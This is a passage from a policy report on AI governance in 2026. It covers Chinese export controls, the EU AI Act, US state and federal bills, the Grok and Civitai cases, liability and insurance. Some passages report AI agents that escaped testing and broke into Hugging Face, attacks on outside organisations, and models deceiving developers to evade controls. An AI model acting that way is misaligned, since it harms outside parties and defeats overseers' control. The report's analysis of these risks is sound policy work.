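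A developer's legal options for a restricted model depend on how foreigners would use it. *技术出口目录修订（上篇）* (2026), an analysis by the Beijing law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal, compares several ways of taking the same model abroad.

| What the Chinese developer does | Treatment under the draft |
|---|---|
| Lets foreigners use a model running in China | Outside the controls |
| Puts a lightweight version on a foreign customer's device | Outside the controls, though the ministry hasn't defined "lightweight" in detail |
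| Runs the model in its own data centre abroad | An export, but may get an automatic licence |
| Gives the weights to a foreign customer | An export that needs a licence, even if the developer keeps the intellectual property |

China's draft leaves hosted access unrestricted, while the American directive on Fable 5 treated it as an export. China's approach does little to prevent distillation or to stop foreigners from using hosted models for attacks.

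The draft is less clear about publishing weights. It exempts anything already in the public domain, including the versions of Qwen and DeepSeek that people have downloaded. ChinaTalk points out that this gives companies a reason to publish large models before the rules are final. The ministry promises easier procedures, such as automatic licences, for new open-source releases. Shivam (2026), in *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem*, reports that a ministry spokesperson spoke of clearing applications as soon as they are filed. Alex Colville, an analyst at the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, said it was unclear what that would mean in practice. Licensing will only record who published what if the ministry approves every application, but the power to refuse one would let it stop a release before anyone has a copy, which no American agency has a standing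 procedure to do.

### Registration, and the status of the draft

One part of the announcement took effect at once. Since 16 October, Chinese companies have had to register before exporting any of the 40 technologies, even if the export was already under way. They must register when they sell a technology abroad, license it to a foreigner, or come under foreign control, and the ministry can add other cases.

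ChinaTalk says no earlier revision of the catalogue came with such a duty, and thinks Beijing wants the data so it can decide what to license. The form has a question about exports made without a contract, a category that may be meant to include open-source releases. The duty to register a foreign takeover follows the case of Manus, a Chinese start-up that had moved to Singapore. Meta agreed to buy it in December 2025, but China reversed the deal after a security review.

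Within a week, Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account affiliated with the state broadcaster CCTV, said that DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered and obtained "open-source and overseas licensing rights". Stan (2026) notes in *DeepSeek and MiniMax cleared to take AI models abroad, state media says* that The Next Web could not verify this, and neither company immediately answered questions from Reuters. If the report is accurate, registration can be quick for companies the government wants to encourage, but the report doesn't show how officials would treat a model they considered dangerous. The account also did not say which models were cleared, and DeepSeek had none above 2 trillion parameters at the time.

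The public consultation closed on 15 November. Yulchon's *China Moves To Expand Export Controls* (2026), posted on 1 December, says the ministries will settle the final scope after the comment period. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *China Proposes Expanded Export Controls On AI, Biomedicine And Solar PV Technologies* (2026), posted on 3 December, still describes the measure as a proposal. Neither suggests that a final version exists, although law firms sometimes post such notes weeks after writing them. In early December, the registration duty therefore appeared to be in force, but the licence requirement did not.

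### What changed in November

Some Chinese developers became more cautious anyway. Ding and Anderson reported for Bloomberg on 17 November that Alibaba had launched its latest flagship Qwen model without publishing the weights. Tencent removed some cyber abilities from its Hy4 model before releasing it that month, and Moonshot did something similar with Kimi K3.1 Pro.

The draft probably contributed, since it would prohibit some offensive cyber tools, and Alibaba's largest models exceed the parameter threshold. According to Trivium China, Chinese officials had also been discussing tighter controls with Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu (now Z.AI) since at least July. But the evidence is mostly timing, and the companies had other reasons to act.

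Alibaba can charge more easily for a flagship model that only it hosts. In October, CrowdStrike said hackers had used DeepSeek's model in attacks on organisations in 14 countries, which gave every Chinese developer reason to fear for its reputation and access to foreign markets. Yao Shunyu, Tencent's chief AI scientist, said models would soon be capable enough in cyber and biology to do real harm. In August, two months before the draft, Z.AI released GLM-5.3 in stages, which included warning organisations about flaws in their systems.

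American pressure, including the threat of sanctions over distillation, may also have mattered. The November chip rule can't explain these decisions, because Commerce issued it only the day before Bloomberg's report. Its effect on Chinese developers will take longer to appear because existing data centres have until February to get licences.

Withholding a model's weights is likely to limit misuse for longer than removing some of its abilities, because people who have the weights can try to restore the removed abilities. Xiaojian Li, founder of the Chinese safety company Fangcun AI, told Bloomberg that removing offensive material from training balanced cost and effectiveness well but couldn't eliminate the risk.

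### Whether controls contain or only delay

After four years of American chip controls, Chinese developers still have less computing power than their American rivals but have stayed within months of the frontier. National Law Review's *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models* reports that CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind in May 2026 and judged GLM-5.2 comparable to an American model released about six months earlier.

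Critics conclude that such controls fail. An essay in Lawfare calls it a fallacy that the United States can stay ahead by denying rivals its technology. An article in Just Security argues that shutting down American open-weight development probably wouldn't slow China and would lead the rest of the world to build on Chinese models instead.

The second argument is stronger than the first. A gap of six or eight months doesn't show that the chip controls failed, because nobody knows how small it would have been without them. Chips also affect how many experiments a developer can run and how many customers it can serve, which a model's test scores don't measure. But the gap does show that the controls have at most briefly delayed Chinese developers in reaching any particular level of ability.

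Under China's top-ten condition, a model that is restricted today could become exportable once ten others have overtaken it, unless it also exceeds one of the fixed thresholds. This would protect a commercial lead quite well, but it is an odd safety measure, because a model doesn't become less able to help an attacker when better ones appear. The fixed thresholds weaken as training becomes more efficient, because developers can fit the same dangerous ability into a smaller model that needs no licence.

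A six-month delay can still help, because defenders can use the time to repair many of the flaws that a new hacking ability would exploit. It helps much less against a new way of making a biological weapon, since developing and distributing a vaccine or better protective equipment can take years.

A capability can be contained permanently only if every country with a developer able to produce it stops that developer from publishing the weights. At the end of November 2026, the United States had no general rule against publishing weights, and China was offering automatic licences to companies that wanted to publish theirs. Each government was mainly trying to keep its technology from rivals, and neither had agreed to hold back a dangerous model if the other did the same.

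### The cost to countries that rely on open weights

Such controls also affect countries outside the rivalry. *Open Weights and Sovereign AI* describes an index of 139 government-backed AI projects outside the United States and China, 50 of which are building language models. Of the 40 that disclose their method, 19 build on an existing open-weight model and another 4 do so in part. If developers stopped releasing new open weights, more than half of these 40 projects would lose their starting point for the next version.

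Shivam notes that the draft wouldn't require Indian companies to stop using copies of Qwen or DeepSeek they have already downloaded. Later models would be the problem, particularly if an Indian business wanted to run one through a global cloud company. Colville expects that compliance work could delay or prevent such partnerships.

Hosted access would remain, but the foreign company providing it, or its government, could cut customers off. After the Fable 5 shutdown, President Macron of France warned at the G7 summit about a United States that "from one day to the next can turn off the switch". A country that moved from Chinese weights to Chinese hosted models would face the same risk from China and would also have to send its data there.

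American businesses would also lose out. Uren (2026), in *China Is Winning The Open-Weight AI War*, reports that a congressional study found 60 per cent of American requests on OpenRouter in August went to open-weight models, most of them Chinese. American models could cost up to 30 times as much per token. Anysphere, which makes the programming tool Cursor, built its own coding model on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. Uren favours the study's proposal that the United States develop its own open-weight alternatives. This would reduce dependence on China but add to the supply of capable models that no government can recall.

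Thorbecke argues in *No, China isn’t killing its open AI (yet)* that Beijing isn't closing off its open models for now but is making clear that it can. A government planning a national model already has to consider that possibility. It can train its own model from scratch, as 17 of the 40 projects do, or save money by building on Chinese weights and accept that the next version may need a licence from Beijing.

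## Laws on developers, deployers and hosting sites

Governments can regulate models inside their own territory, wherever the developer is based, whereas export licences apply only when a model or chip crosses a border. Domestic laws can bind the developer, anyone who modifies the model, the deployer (the person or organisation that puts it to use) and the sites that host it. The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, is the most complete law of this kind.

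### Who answers for a model under the EU AI Act

The Act's duties for a general-purpose model begin when the developer, which the Act calls the provider, places it on the EU market. This happens when the developer first supplies the model there in the course of a commercial activity, whether free or paid, as a download or a hosted service. Moonshot therefore almost certainly placed Kimi K3 on the EU market in July 2026, although the company is Chinese and gives the weights away.

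According to the Arabic-language news site Arab48 (2026), providers must document their models, explain the models' abilities and limits to companies that build on them, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training material. If a model poses what the Act calls systemic risk, the provider must also test it with simulated attacks, reduce the risks it finds, report serious incidents and protect the model from hackers.

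The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the threshold in China's draft export rules. K3 would exceed the Act's threshold after training on about 16 trillion tokens, roughly as many as Moonshot used to train the much smaller K2. The Commission can also designate a model as posing systemic risk if it took less computation to train but is capable enough.

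Providers of open-source models don't have to prepare the technical documentation or the information for other companies, though they still need the copyright policy and the training summary. This exemption excludes models with systemic risk and requires a free and open-source licence. The Commission's July 2025 guidelines rule out licences that require a separate commercial agreement for certain uses, as K3's does for large hosting companies. Moonshot would therefore probably fail both conditions.

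Models on the market before 2 August 2025, such as DeepSeek's R1 and Meta's Llama 4, have until August 2027 to comply.

Under the guidelines, people who modify a model also become providers, with duties limited to the modification, if they use more than a third as much computing as the original training took. Very few people use that much. The attempts to restore dangerous biology knowledge in *Deep Ignorance* used less than a thousandth as much text as the original training. Someone can therefore change what a model will do for an attacker by removing its safeguards, without taking on any duties as a provider.

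The table shows how the Act would treat different people who handle K3.

| Person or company | Position under the AI Act |
|---|---|
| Moonshot | Provider of the model, probably with the extra duties for systemic risk |
| A company that fine-tunes K3 lightly and resells it | Usually no duties as a model provider |
| A company that turns K3 into a tool for screening job applicants | Provider of a high-risk system, with duties from December 2027 |
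| An employer that uses the tool | Deployer, which must supervise and monitor it from December 2027 |
| Hugging Face, which stores the file | Not the provider, though other EU law covers illegal content on its site |
| Someone who runs K3 at home for private purposes | Outside the Act, but subject to ordinary criminal law |

Moonshot remains responsible for the original model but cannot see what the others do with their copies. According to Özcan and colleagues, the EU's voluntary code of practice acknowledges this difficulty. It encourages developers of open models to concentrate on pre-release safeguards, clear documentation and warnings to downstream companies.

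### What the Commission can order

Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the duties on providers of general-purpose models. Its main powers are to evaluate a model, restrict access to it, and fine the provider up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). The percentage sets the maximum fine for companies with turnover above €500 million.

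The Commission can also order a provider to withdraw a model, which stops further supply, or to recall it, which means taking back or disabling what customers already have. For a hosted model, the two orders have much the same effect, because the provider can switch off both new and existing access. Moonshot could obey an order to withdraw its open-weight model K3 by deleting its uploads, but it could not obey a recall order, whatever the fine, because it cannot take back or disable copies that others have downloaded.

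Collecting a fine from a foreign company may also be difficult. Providers based outside the EU generally have to appoint a representative inside it, which gives the Commission a point of contact, but the representative's office may hold few assets to seize. A company that earns revenue in Europe has a stronger reason to pay, since the Commission can restrict its sales there.

So far the Commission has mostly requested information. It sent its first formal requests on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Arab48 reports more than 30 recipients, some of them Chinese, and stresses that a request does not imply a violation. The Commission has not named the recipients.

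The Commission sent further questions to OpenAI and Anthropic after their agents attacked outside organisations, according to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*. In late November, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) still described this as questioning. Public reports up to the start of December mention no order restricting or recalling a model and no fine on a model provider. Four months is a short time for a new regulator, so the absence of orders is weak evidence of how the Commission will use its powers.

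The inquiry into the two American companies raises the question of whether the Act covers a model that escapes during testing. The Act exempts research and testing before a model reaches the market, and the agents that broke into Hugging Face did so during a test. A Commission official told reporters that the rules do not apply during testing but do apply if a model leaves the test environment and affects the EU market. Punto Informatico expects companies to challenge this broad reading. They would have a reasonable case, because a model that escapes has not been supplied to anyone in the course of business. But if they succeeded, the Act would barely cover some of the most serious incidents of 2026.

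### Late rules that reward early release

The duties on high-risk systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026 to uses such as recruitment and credit scoring, and a year later to AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The Digital Omnibus, an amending law that entered into force on 27 July 2026, postponed both dates. The Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for uses such as recruitment and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as toys and lifts. The technical standards and some of the national enforcement authorities were late.

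The transitional rule gives companies a further reason to release early, besides the commercial ones. A high-risk system already on the market when the duties begin falls under them only if its design changes significantly afterwards. A company that launches a recruitment tool in November 2027 can therefore go on selling the same design without meeting the new requirements, while a rival that launches in January 2028 must meet them from the start. The exemption is reasonable for products designed before the rules existed, but less so for those designed since 2024, when the outline of the rules was already known.

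### American state laws and the proposed federal ones

The United States has no federal law of this kind, but three states have laws on the largest developers. Broadband Breakfast's *Who Determines the Rules, Who Pays for the Infrastructure?* (2026) compares California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois' SB 315. Two federal bills introduced on 23 July 2026, the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a House bill, and the AI Kill Switch Act, would go further. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) describes the second.

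| Law | Who must comply | When | What authorities can do after release |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53, California | Developers that train a model with over 10^26 operations, with heavier duties above $500 million in annual revenue | Since January 2026 | Receive incident reports and seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation |
| RAISE Act, New York | Large developers of similar models | From January 2027 | Receive incident reports, supervise through a new state office and seek penalties |
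| SB 315, Illinois | Developers of the most advanced models | Annual independent audits from 2028 | Learn from the audits whether a developer follows its own safeguards |
| FRONTIER Act, proposed | Developers above 10^26 operations, with two heavier tiers based on revenue and spending | Not yet law | Suspend or restrict a model for up to 45 days, then for 90 days at a time |
| AI Kill Switch Act, proposed | Companies whose system cost over $100 million in computing to train and earned at least $500 million the year before | Not yet law | Order a slowdown or shutdown |

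The laws in California and New York mainly require companies to publish safety plans and report accidents. Neither lets officials take a dangerous model off the market. New York's legislature first passed a version that barred developers from deploying a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the governor and legislators dropped that ban when they agreed on the final text.

OpenAI and Anthropic helped shape the laws in New York and Illinois, according to Broadband Breakfast. OpenAI calls the approach "reverse federalism", meaning that matching state laws can set a national standard before Congress does. Companies know which requirements are workable, but they are unlikely to volunteer for one that would let a state switch off their best product.

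### How a federal emergency order would work

Under the FRONTIER Act, the commerce secretary could act if a model posed an imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of doing more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The procedure would run as follows:

1. The secretary makes a preliminary determination and issues a provisional order. The developer normally gets a chance to fix the problem first, unless the danger is too urgent.
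2. The developer has 10 days to ask for a hearing, and the secretary must decide within 30 days of the request. The government has to show its evidence and prove its case.
3. The provisional order lapses after 45 days at most. To continue the restriction, the secretary must publish a written finding and issue a final order, which lasts 90 days and can be renewed on a new finding.

An order could cover all or some uses of a model, including use inside the company. It would have to state what the developer must do to get the order lifted, which the Commerce Department's letter about Fable 5 did not. The bill would make this procedure the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a model because of imminent catastrophic risk, so Commerce could no longer use an export letter for that purpose.

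However, the developer usually could not challenge a provisional order in court except on constitutional grounds. Under the bill, a shutdown as long as Fable 5's, which lasted 19 days, could begin and end before a judge had looked at the evidence.

The fine for breaking an order under the FRONTIER Act would be up to $10 million a day. That is less than 5 per cent of Anthropic's daily revenue, based on its annual run-rate of $81 billion. In *AI #179 Part 2*, the blogger thezvi makes the same objection to the AI Kill Switch Act's fine of $20 million a day, and concludes that the power to get a court injunction matters more. The FRONTIER Act also provides for injunctions. Anyone who wilfully breaks an order could face up to 10 years in prison, which executives are likely to take more seriously than the fine.

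The order has a gap for open-weight models. It would cover modified versions of the named model and later models trained in substantial part on its outputs, but it would bind only the developer, its affiliates and successors, and anyone who knows of the order and acts together with them. A hosting site that kept offering the developer's own upload might fall into that last group. Someone with no connection to the developer who had downloaded the weights a month earlier and fine-tuned them would probably not be bound, even though the order covered his version of the model.

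### Thresholds that miss the leading open models

If ChinaTalk is right that no Chinese model released by October had reached 10^26 training operations, neither the FRONTIER Act's emergency power nor SB 53 would have covered any of them, including K3. The laws aimed at the most dangerous models would have missed most of the best open-weight ones. The EU's lower threshold probably covers several of them.

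A threshold based on computing also catches less each year as algorithms improve. At the rate Pilz and colleagues report for image recognition, a model that takes 10^26 operations to train today would take about 4 × 10^25 in a year and 1.6 × 10^25 in two. Under the FRONTIER Act, officials must consider such progress when they review the threshold, but they can only raise it. The Canary Institute's *Congress Moves at Tech Pace* (2026), a generally favourable reading of the bill, asks Congress to reverse this so that officials can lower the threshold.

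Fixed thresholds let developers work out in advance whether the law applies, and let small companies ignore it. A supporter of the bill, quoted by the Office of Rep. Obernolte, argues that tying the rules to very large research budgets spares smaller innovators needless paperwork. This is a fair argument for keeping a threshold, but not for fixing it permanently at a level that already exempts today's best open models.

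The Kill Switch bill covers systems based on their revenue in the previous year, so a new model starts out exempt. thezvi points out that the first day is the most dangerous. The bill doesn't cover open-weight models, since nobody can build a kill switch into a file that other people control. It also covers only incidents outside structured testing. Its sponsors introduced it two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach, but Broadband Breakfast notes that the breach began inside a test of an unreleased OpenAI model.

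### What regulators would know

An emergency power is of little use if officials don't learn about the emergency promptly. The FRONTIER Act would require developers to report within 72 hours when someone steals a model's weights, when a model deceives its developer to get around controls, or when the developer loses control of it. Developers would have to report these incidents even if no harm followed. But the Canary Institute finds that the bill gives officials no power to demand documents or compel testimony, and no money to hire investigators.

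The institute also found that only outside verifiers would have to alert the secretary to an imminent danger, and only the top tier of developers, about five companies, would have to hire a verifier. Employees of any company could report a danger confidentially, but the bill, unlike an earlier draft, would not protect them from being fired for it.

All these reports would come from developers, who know a good deal about their own hosted models and almost nothing about downloaded copies.

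### The federal bill in Congress

Congress has moved more slowly than the companies. In August, Rep. Suhas Subramanyam pushed for a September committee vote on the FRONTIER Act and for new language in the bill on containing models (Kelley, 2026, *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*). By mid-September the bill was still waiting for a hearing, and its sponsor, Jay Obernolte, called the process "frustratingly slow" (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*).

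The main dispute is over state law. The bill as introduced would stop states from imposing new duties on developers for risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reports. Its sponsors list the laws in California, New York and Illinois among those it would displace. The bill lets state attorneys general sue over some violations, so thezvi slightly overstates the problem in worrying that nobody else could step in if the federal official in charge had no interest in enforcement. But states could not write stricter rules of their own.

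On 19 November the bill's Democratic sponsor, Lori Trahan, outlined a revision that would preserve stronger state laws and let officials order developers to fix inadequate safeguards. The full text had not appeared ten days later, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).

Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026. Crowell & Moring, in *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), sees support in both parties for rules on the most advanced models, but considers their scope and timing uncertain with a Republican president. Lau, Frame and colleagues, in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026), think the states may act first.

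### Italy and DeepSeek

Older laws have produced faster results than the new ones. On 28 January 2025, eight days after DeepSeek released R1, Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, asked the two Chinese companies behind the DeepSeek service what personal data they collected and where they stored it. The next day the app disappeared from Apple's and Google's Italian app stores. The companies replied that they did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to them. The Garante called the answer entirely insufficient, and on 30 January it ordered them to immediately stop processing Italian users' data.

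The order applied to DeepSeek's service. R1's weights were on Hugging Face under a licence that let anyone use them, so an Italian company could still download them or rent the model from another provider. Microsoft had begun offering R1 on its cloud the day before the order.

This did not defeat the purpose of the Garante's order, which was to protect personal data, because someone who runs R1 on their own computer sends no data to DeepSeek. But the same order would have achieved very little if the authority had been worried about what a model could do, such as help people make weapons.

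DeepSeek eventually cooperated with a European regulator, despite having claimed to be beyond the reach of European law. Italy's competition authority opened a separate case in June 2025 over the lack of clear warnings that the chatbot could make things up. It closed the case in January 2026 after the companies accepted binding commitments to improve the warnings. A foreign developer may cooperate if it wants customers in a country, but that incentive doesn't apply to an anonymous developer that wants nothing from the country.

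### Grok's sexualised images

At the end of December 2025, users of the social network X began asking Grok, a chatbot made by X's owner, Elon Musk's company xAI, to undress people in photographs, and Grok posted the results publicly. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated from a sample that Grok had produced about 3 million sexualised images in 11 days, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children.

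Within days, Indonesia and Malaysia blocked Grok, on 10 and 11 January 2026 respectively. On 12 January the British regulator Ofcom opened an investigation into X under the Online Safety Act, which allows fines of up to 10 per cent of worldwide revenue. On 26 January the European Commission opened proceedings under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms.

X had by then limited image generation on the network to paying users. On 14 January it said it would stop Grok from editing pictures of real people into revealing clothing, and would block such images in countries where they were illegal. Indonesia and Malaysia lifted their blocks on Grok within about three weeks. Journalists could still get such images from Grok, but because xAI ran the image generator on its own servers, it could change the generator for everyone at once.

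Ofcom could investigate X for the images that people shared there, but it said in February that it could not investigate how the separate Grok app created them, because of the way British law treats chatbots. The law therefore covered only one of the two routes to the public, even though the same company owned both and used the same model to make the same kind of image.

Since 2 December 2026, the EU has banned the sale and use of AI systems that produce child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent. The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026) reports fines of up to €35 million or 7 per cent of worldwide turnover. The ban took effect eleven months after the Grok affair, which is quick for EU legislation but a long wait for people whose pictures were already circulating.

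The Act's broad exemption for open-source systems does not cover prohibited practices, so a company cannot avoid the ban by publishing its weights. A hobbyist who uploads a modified image generator for free may avoid it, because the Act's duties mostly apply to commercial or professional activity. Prosecutors can charge the person who makes or shares the pictures if the police can identify that person.

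### Payment companies and Civitai

Civitai is a website where users share image generators they have fine-tuned, often to draw a particular style or person. Some users made models of real women, usually celebrities, and used the models to create pornography. Civitai's rules forbade sexual images of real people, but anyone could download a model and ignore the rules.

In April 2025 Civitai tightened its rules on explicit content under pressure from the companies that processed its card payments. Its card processor found the changes insufficient and cut it off in May. Civitai then banned all models that depicted real people, although no regulator had ordered it to, and cited both new laws and payment companies as reasons.

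Payment companies have this influence because a website needs income to pay for storage and computing, and few companies process card payments. Some laws now deliberately use this influence. Under the Online Safety Act, Ofcom can ask a court to order payment providers and advertisers to stop dealing with a site that breaks the law.

The pressure led Civitai to ban the models, but it did not stop them from spreading. In July 2025, 404 Media reported that users had saved more than 5,000 of the banned models and uploaded them to Hugging Face under names that did not reveal whom they depicted. Hugging Face could also remove the models once someone identified them, but people who already had copies could keep using them.

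Private pressure also lacks the protections of a legal order. A card company can object to lawful adult material as easily as to abuse, and the site cannot appeal to a judge. Civitai announced the same summer that it would block British visitors because it could not afford to comply with the Online Safety Act. Compliance is harder for small hosts than for large companies, which can spread the cost over millions of customers. Strict rules may therefore leave fewer hosts, and those that remain may include the ones least inclined to obey.

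### How much harm the law can reach

Despite these cases, law may still be able to limit the harm from open weights, because most of it arguably passes through companies that a court can find. Few people who want a fake nude will install an image generator and learn to use it. StartupCafe's *Intră în aplicare interzicerea aplicațiilor AI de „nudificare” în Uniunea Europeană* (2026) notes that app stores are often the main way people reach nudification apps. On the first day of the EU ban, the Commission asked Google Play, Apple's App Store, Google Search and Meta how they keep such apps off their services.

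The same applies to large text models, at least for now. Most people who use K3 rent it from hosting companies that regulators can identify and fine, and that can take a model down when told to. The Grok images appeared on a network with hundreds of millions of users, which probably let them cause far more harm in a fortnight than a hidden model could have, but also made them easy to stop.

This argument is convincing for harms that grow with the number of users. If a law makes nine out of ten casual users give up, the number of victims of casual abuse will fall by roughly nine-tenths. For the same reason, requiring hosting sites to look for renamed copies of a banned model would probably prevent more abuse than a recall order that the developer cannot carry out.

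Regulating hosting companies is much less effective against harms that a single group can cause. Suppose 100 groups want a model's help to make a biological weapon, and hosting companies detect and stop 95 of them. The remaining five are likely to be the most skilled and best funded, because those groups can buy a server and run a private copy. The danger would therefore fall by much less than 95 per cent.

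Smaller models are gaining abilities that once needed a data centre, and image generators already run on an ordinary gaming computer. This helps explain why offenders can make child abuse images without using a hosting company.

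## Liability, insurance and agreements to slow down

Orders and fines depend on an official acting in time. A government can instead change a developer's financial incentives and let it decide when to release. A developer that must pay for harm to third parties has more reason to spend an extra week testing, and it loses less by waiting if its rivals have agreed to wait too.

### How liability makes a company count harm to others

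Tort law lets people sue those who harm them, even without a contract. The victim usually has to prove negligence, meaning that the company failed to take reasonable care. A company that took reasonable care pays nothing, however much damage its model did, so it gains little by being more careful than a court would expect.

Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University, wants developers of the most advanced models to face strict liability, meaning they would pay for harm their models cause even if they had been careful. He points out in *Your AI Breaks It?* that the law already applies this rule to people who blast with dynamite or keep tigers. Strict liability gives developers a reason to look for precautions that no judge or regulator has thought of.

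Lawyers disagree about how much tort law can do. Matthew van der Merwe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung see it mostly as a "gap-filler" until governments have proper regulations. In *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, Weil (2024) replies that liability deals directly with the main problem, that developers create risks for other people.

### Where liability fails

Victims still have to prove that the model caused the harm. Suppose a criminal group plans an attack with the help of a chatbot, two textbooks and an online forum. The victims would have to show that the attack would have failed, or done less damage, without the chatbot. Their lawyers could demand the developer's logs if the developer hosted the model, but a copy that the group ran privately may have left no logs.

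A company's limited assets weaken liability even when the cause of an accident is clear. In the earlier example, a week's delay cost $156 million and cut the expected damage from a $500 billion accident by $500 million, so a company liable for all the damage would wait. If the company could pay only $100 billion before going bankrupt, the delay would cut its expected liability by just $100 million, less than the $156 million cost, and it would release the system without waiting.

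Courts may also stop well short of bankrupting a company. In 2025 a judge let authors bring a class action against Anthropic for copying pirated books, and the maximum statutory damages ran into the hundreds of billions of dollars. Anthropic settled for $1.5 billion, about a week's revenue at its October 2026 run rate. Obsolete's *Anthropic Faces Potentially “Business-Ending” Copyright Lawsuit* notes that judges routinely cut enormous awards and rarely force a large company out of business. Victims of a cyberattack would probably have a harder case than the authors, who could point to particular books that Anthropic had copied.

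When a model's weights are public, a victim may have nobody worth suing. The person who removed the model's safeguards may be anonymous or have no money, and the original developer may have no assets in the victim's country. Courts would also have to decide whether Moonshot, for example, should pay for harm a stranger caused with an altered copy of Kimi K3. If developers are liable for such harm, few companies with much to lose will publish capable models. Otherwise, a company could reduce its liability by publishing a model instead of hosting it, even though publishing gives up most of its control.

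### Charging for the disaster that nearly happened

*Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (Weil, 2024) proposes addressing the problem of limited assets by using punitive damages to make developers pay before a catastrophe happens. Punitive damages are paid on top of compensation, and courts normally reserve them for malicious or reckless conduct. Under Weil's proposal, a court would add them when a smaller accident shows that the developer had taken a risk too large for anyone to compensate afterwards.

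Suppose a model escapes and does $10 million of damage to a hospital's network. Experts testify that the same failure had a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a disaster whose damage would exceed what the company could pay by $4 trillion. The court would award $10 million in compensation and $4 billion in punitive damages (0.001 × $4 trillion). The company could pay that, and a developer that expected such awards would have a reason to prevent a disaster it could never pay for.

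The Hugging Face break-in would be a natural case for this rule. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in September that the break-in did minimal economic damage, but that a more capable swarm of agents with similar faults could have caused a catastrophe.

The strongest objection is that companies might learn to avoid small accidents without reducing the risk of a large one. A developer could train its model to behave well wherever a mistake would lead to a lawsuit, and the public would lose the warning that small accidents provide. In the discussion of *Tort law can play an important role in mitigating AI risk*, Weil accepts this possibility. He therefore wants the size of the award to depend heavily on how closely the small harm and the disaster are linked, so that awards are large only if preventing the small accident would also make the disaster less likely.

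This is sensible in principle, but courts would have to estimate a link that nobody has measured. If the hospital's experts say 1 in 1,000 and the company's say 1 in a million, the punitive award could be $4 billion or $4 million. The US Supreme Court also said in *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003) that the Constitution will rarely allow punitive damages of more than about nine times the compensation. In this example they are 400 times the compensation.

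### Compulsory insurance

Weil would also require developers to carry liability insurance, with more cover for models that have more dangerous capabilities, according to Harvard Law School's *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic AI Risk*. The company in the earlier example can pay only $100 billion towards a $500 billion accident. If it had to insure the other $400 billion, and the insurer priced the risk accurately, a week of testing would cut its premium by $400 million. Testing would also reduce its own expected liability by $100 million. The total saving of $500 million is well above the $156 million that the delay costs, so the company would wait.

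The weak point is pricing, because insurers normally set premiums from past claims and there are none for an AI catastrophe. An insurer that cannot tell a 0.3 per cent risk from a 0.2 per cent one would charge the same for both, so testing would not lower the AI company's premium. Few insurers would promise to pay $400 billion for a single accident. A government could require only as much cover as insurers are willing to provide, but this would leave out the worst accidents. Requiring more would amount to a ban. Weil's framework leaves the uninsurable risks to punitive damages, so it depends on courts accepting such damages.

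### Regulatory markets

An insurer inspects its customers to protect its own money. Clark and Hadfield (2020), in *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety*, propose making inspection a business in itself. Jack Clark then worked at OpenAI and later co-founded Anthropic, and Gillian Hadfield is a legal scholar. Their system would work in four steps:

1. The government sets a goal, such as a maximum accident rate for commercial drones.
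2. It licenses private regulators that can show their methods meet the goal.
3. Every company in the industry must buy the services of one of these regulators and follow its rules.
4. The government checks the results and withdraws the licence of any regulator that falls short.

In *Regulatory Markets*, Hadfield and Clark (2026) propose that governments make the decisions about values while private regulators compete to find the best methods. They argue that this would solve two problems: legislatures struggle to turn goals into technical rules quickly, and leaving the rules to industry lets private companies make decisions about values that elected governments should make.

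However, the companies that a private regulator oversees also pay it, so it may attract more customers by being lenient. Credit-rating agencies had the same conflict of interest before the 2008 financial crisis. Hadfield and Clark rely on the government to prevent this through a "formal, publicized procedure for regulating the regulator" (quoted in Schwartz Reisman Institute, *What are regulatory markets?*, 2020). That could work for drone crashes, because a lax regulator's customers would soon have more of them. It would work much less well for catastrophes, because the customers of lax and strict regulators could both go ten years without one.

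The proposal remains mostly theoretical. The Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Can a market-based regulatory framework help govern AI?* describes an April 2024 workshop at which 33 experts discussed how to put it into practice. Developers have begun to hire evaluators themselves. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel*, a hostile opinion article, claims that Anthropic is paying the consulting firm Accenture $1 billion over five years to evaluate it. If that is right, Accenture risks losing about $200 million a year if it upsets Anthropic, and it has no licence that could be revoked if it favours Anthropic in its evaluations.

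### Why companies might wait together

Liability alone would not stop companies from racing. In Gan's model, the chance of catastrophe was still 33 per cent when each company bore the full cost of the danger it added, because each still gained by getting ahead. An agreement to slow down addresses that incentive.

Suppose that a week's delay costs a company $156 million if its rivals also wait, but $1.56 billion if they release and take its customers. A company that expects testing that week to save it $500 million would accept a joint delay but refuse to wait alone. If its rivals did wait, though, it could do even better by breaking its promise and taking their customers. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes this problem as a prisoner's dilemma. The companies therefore need a way to check that the others are keeping to the deal.

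### The calls to pace the frontier

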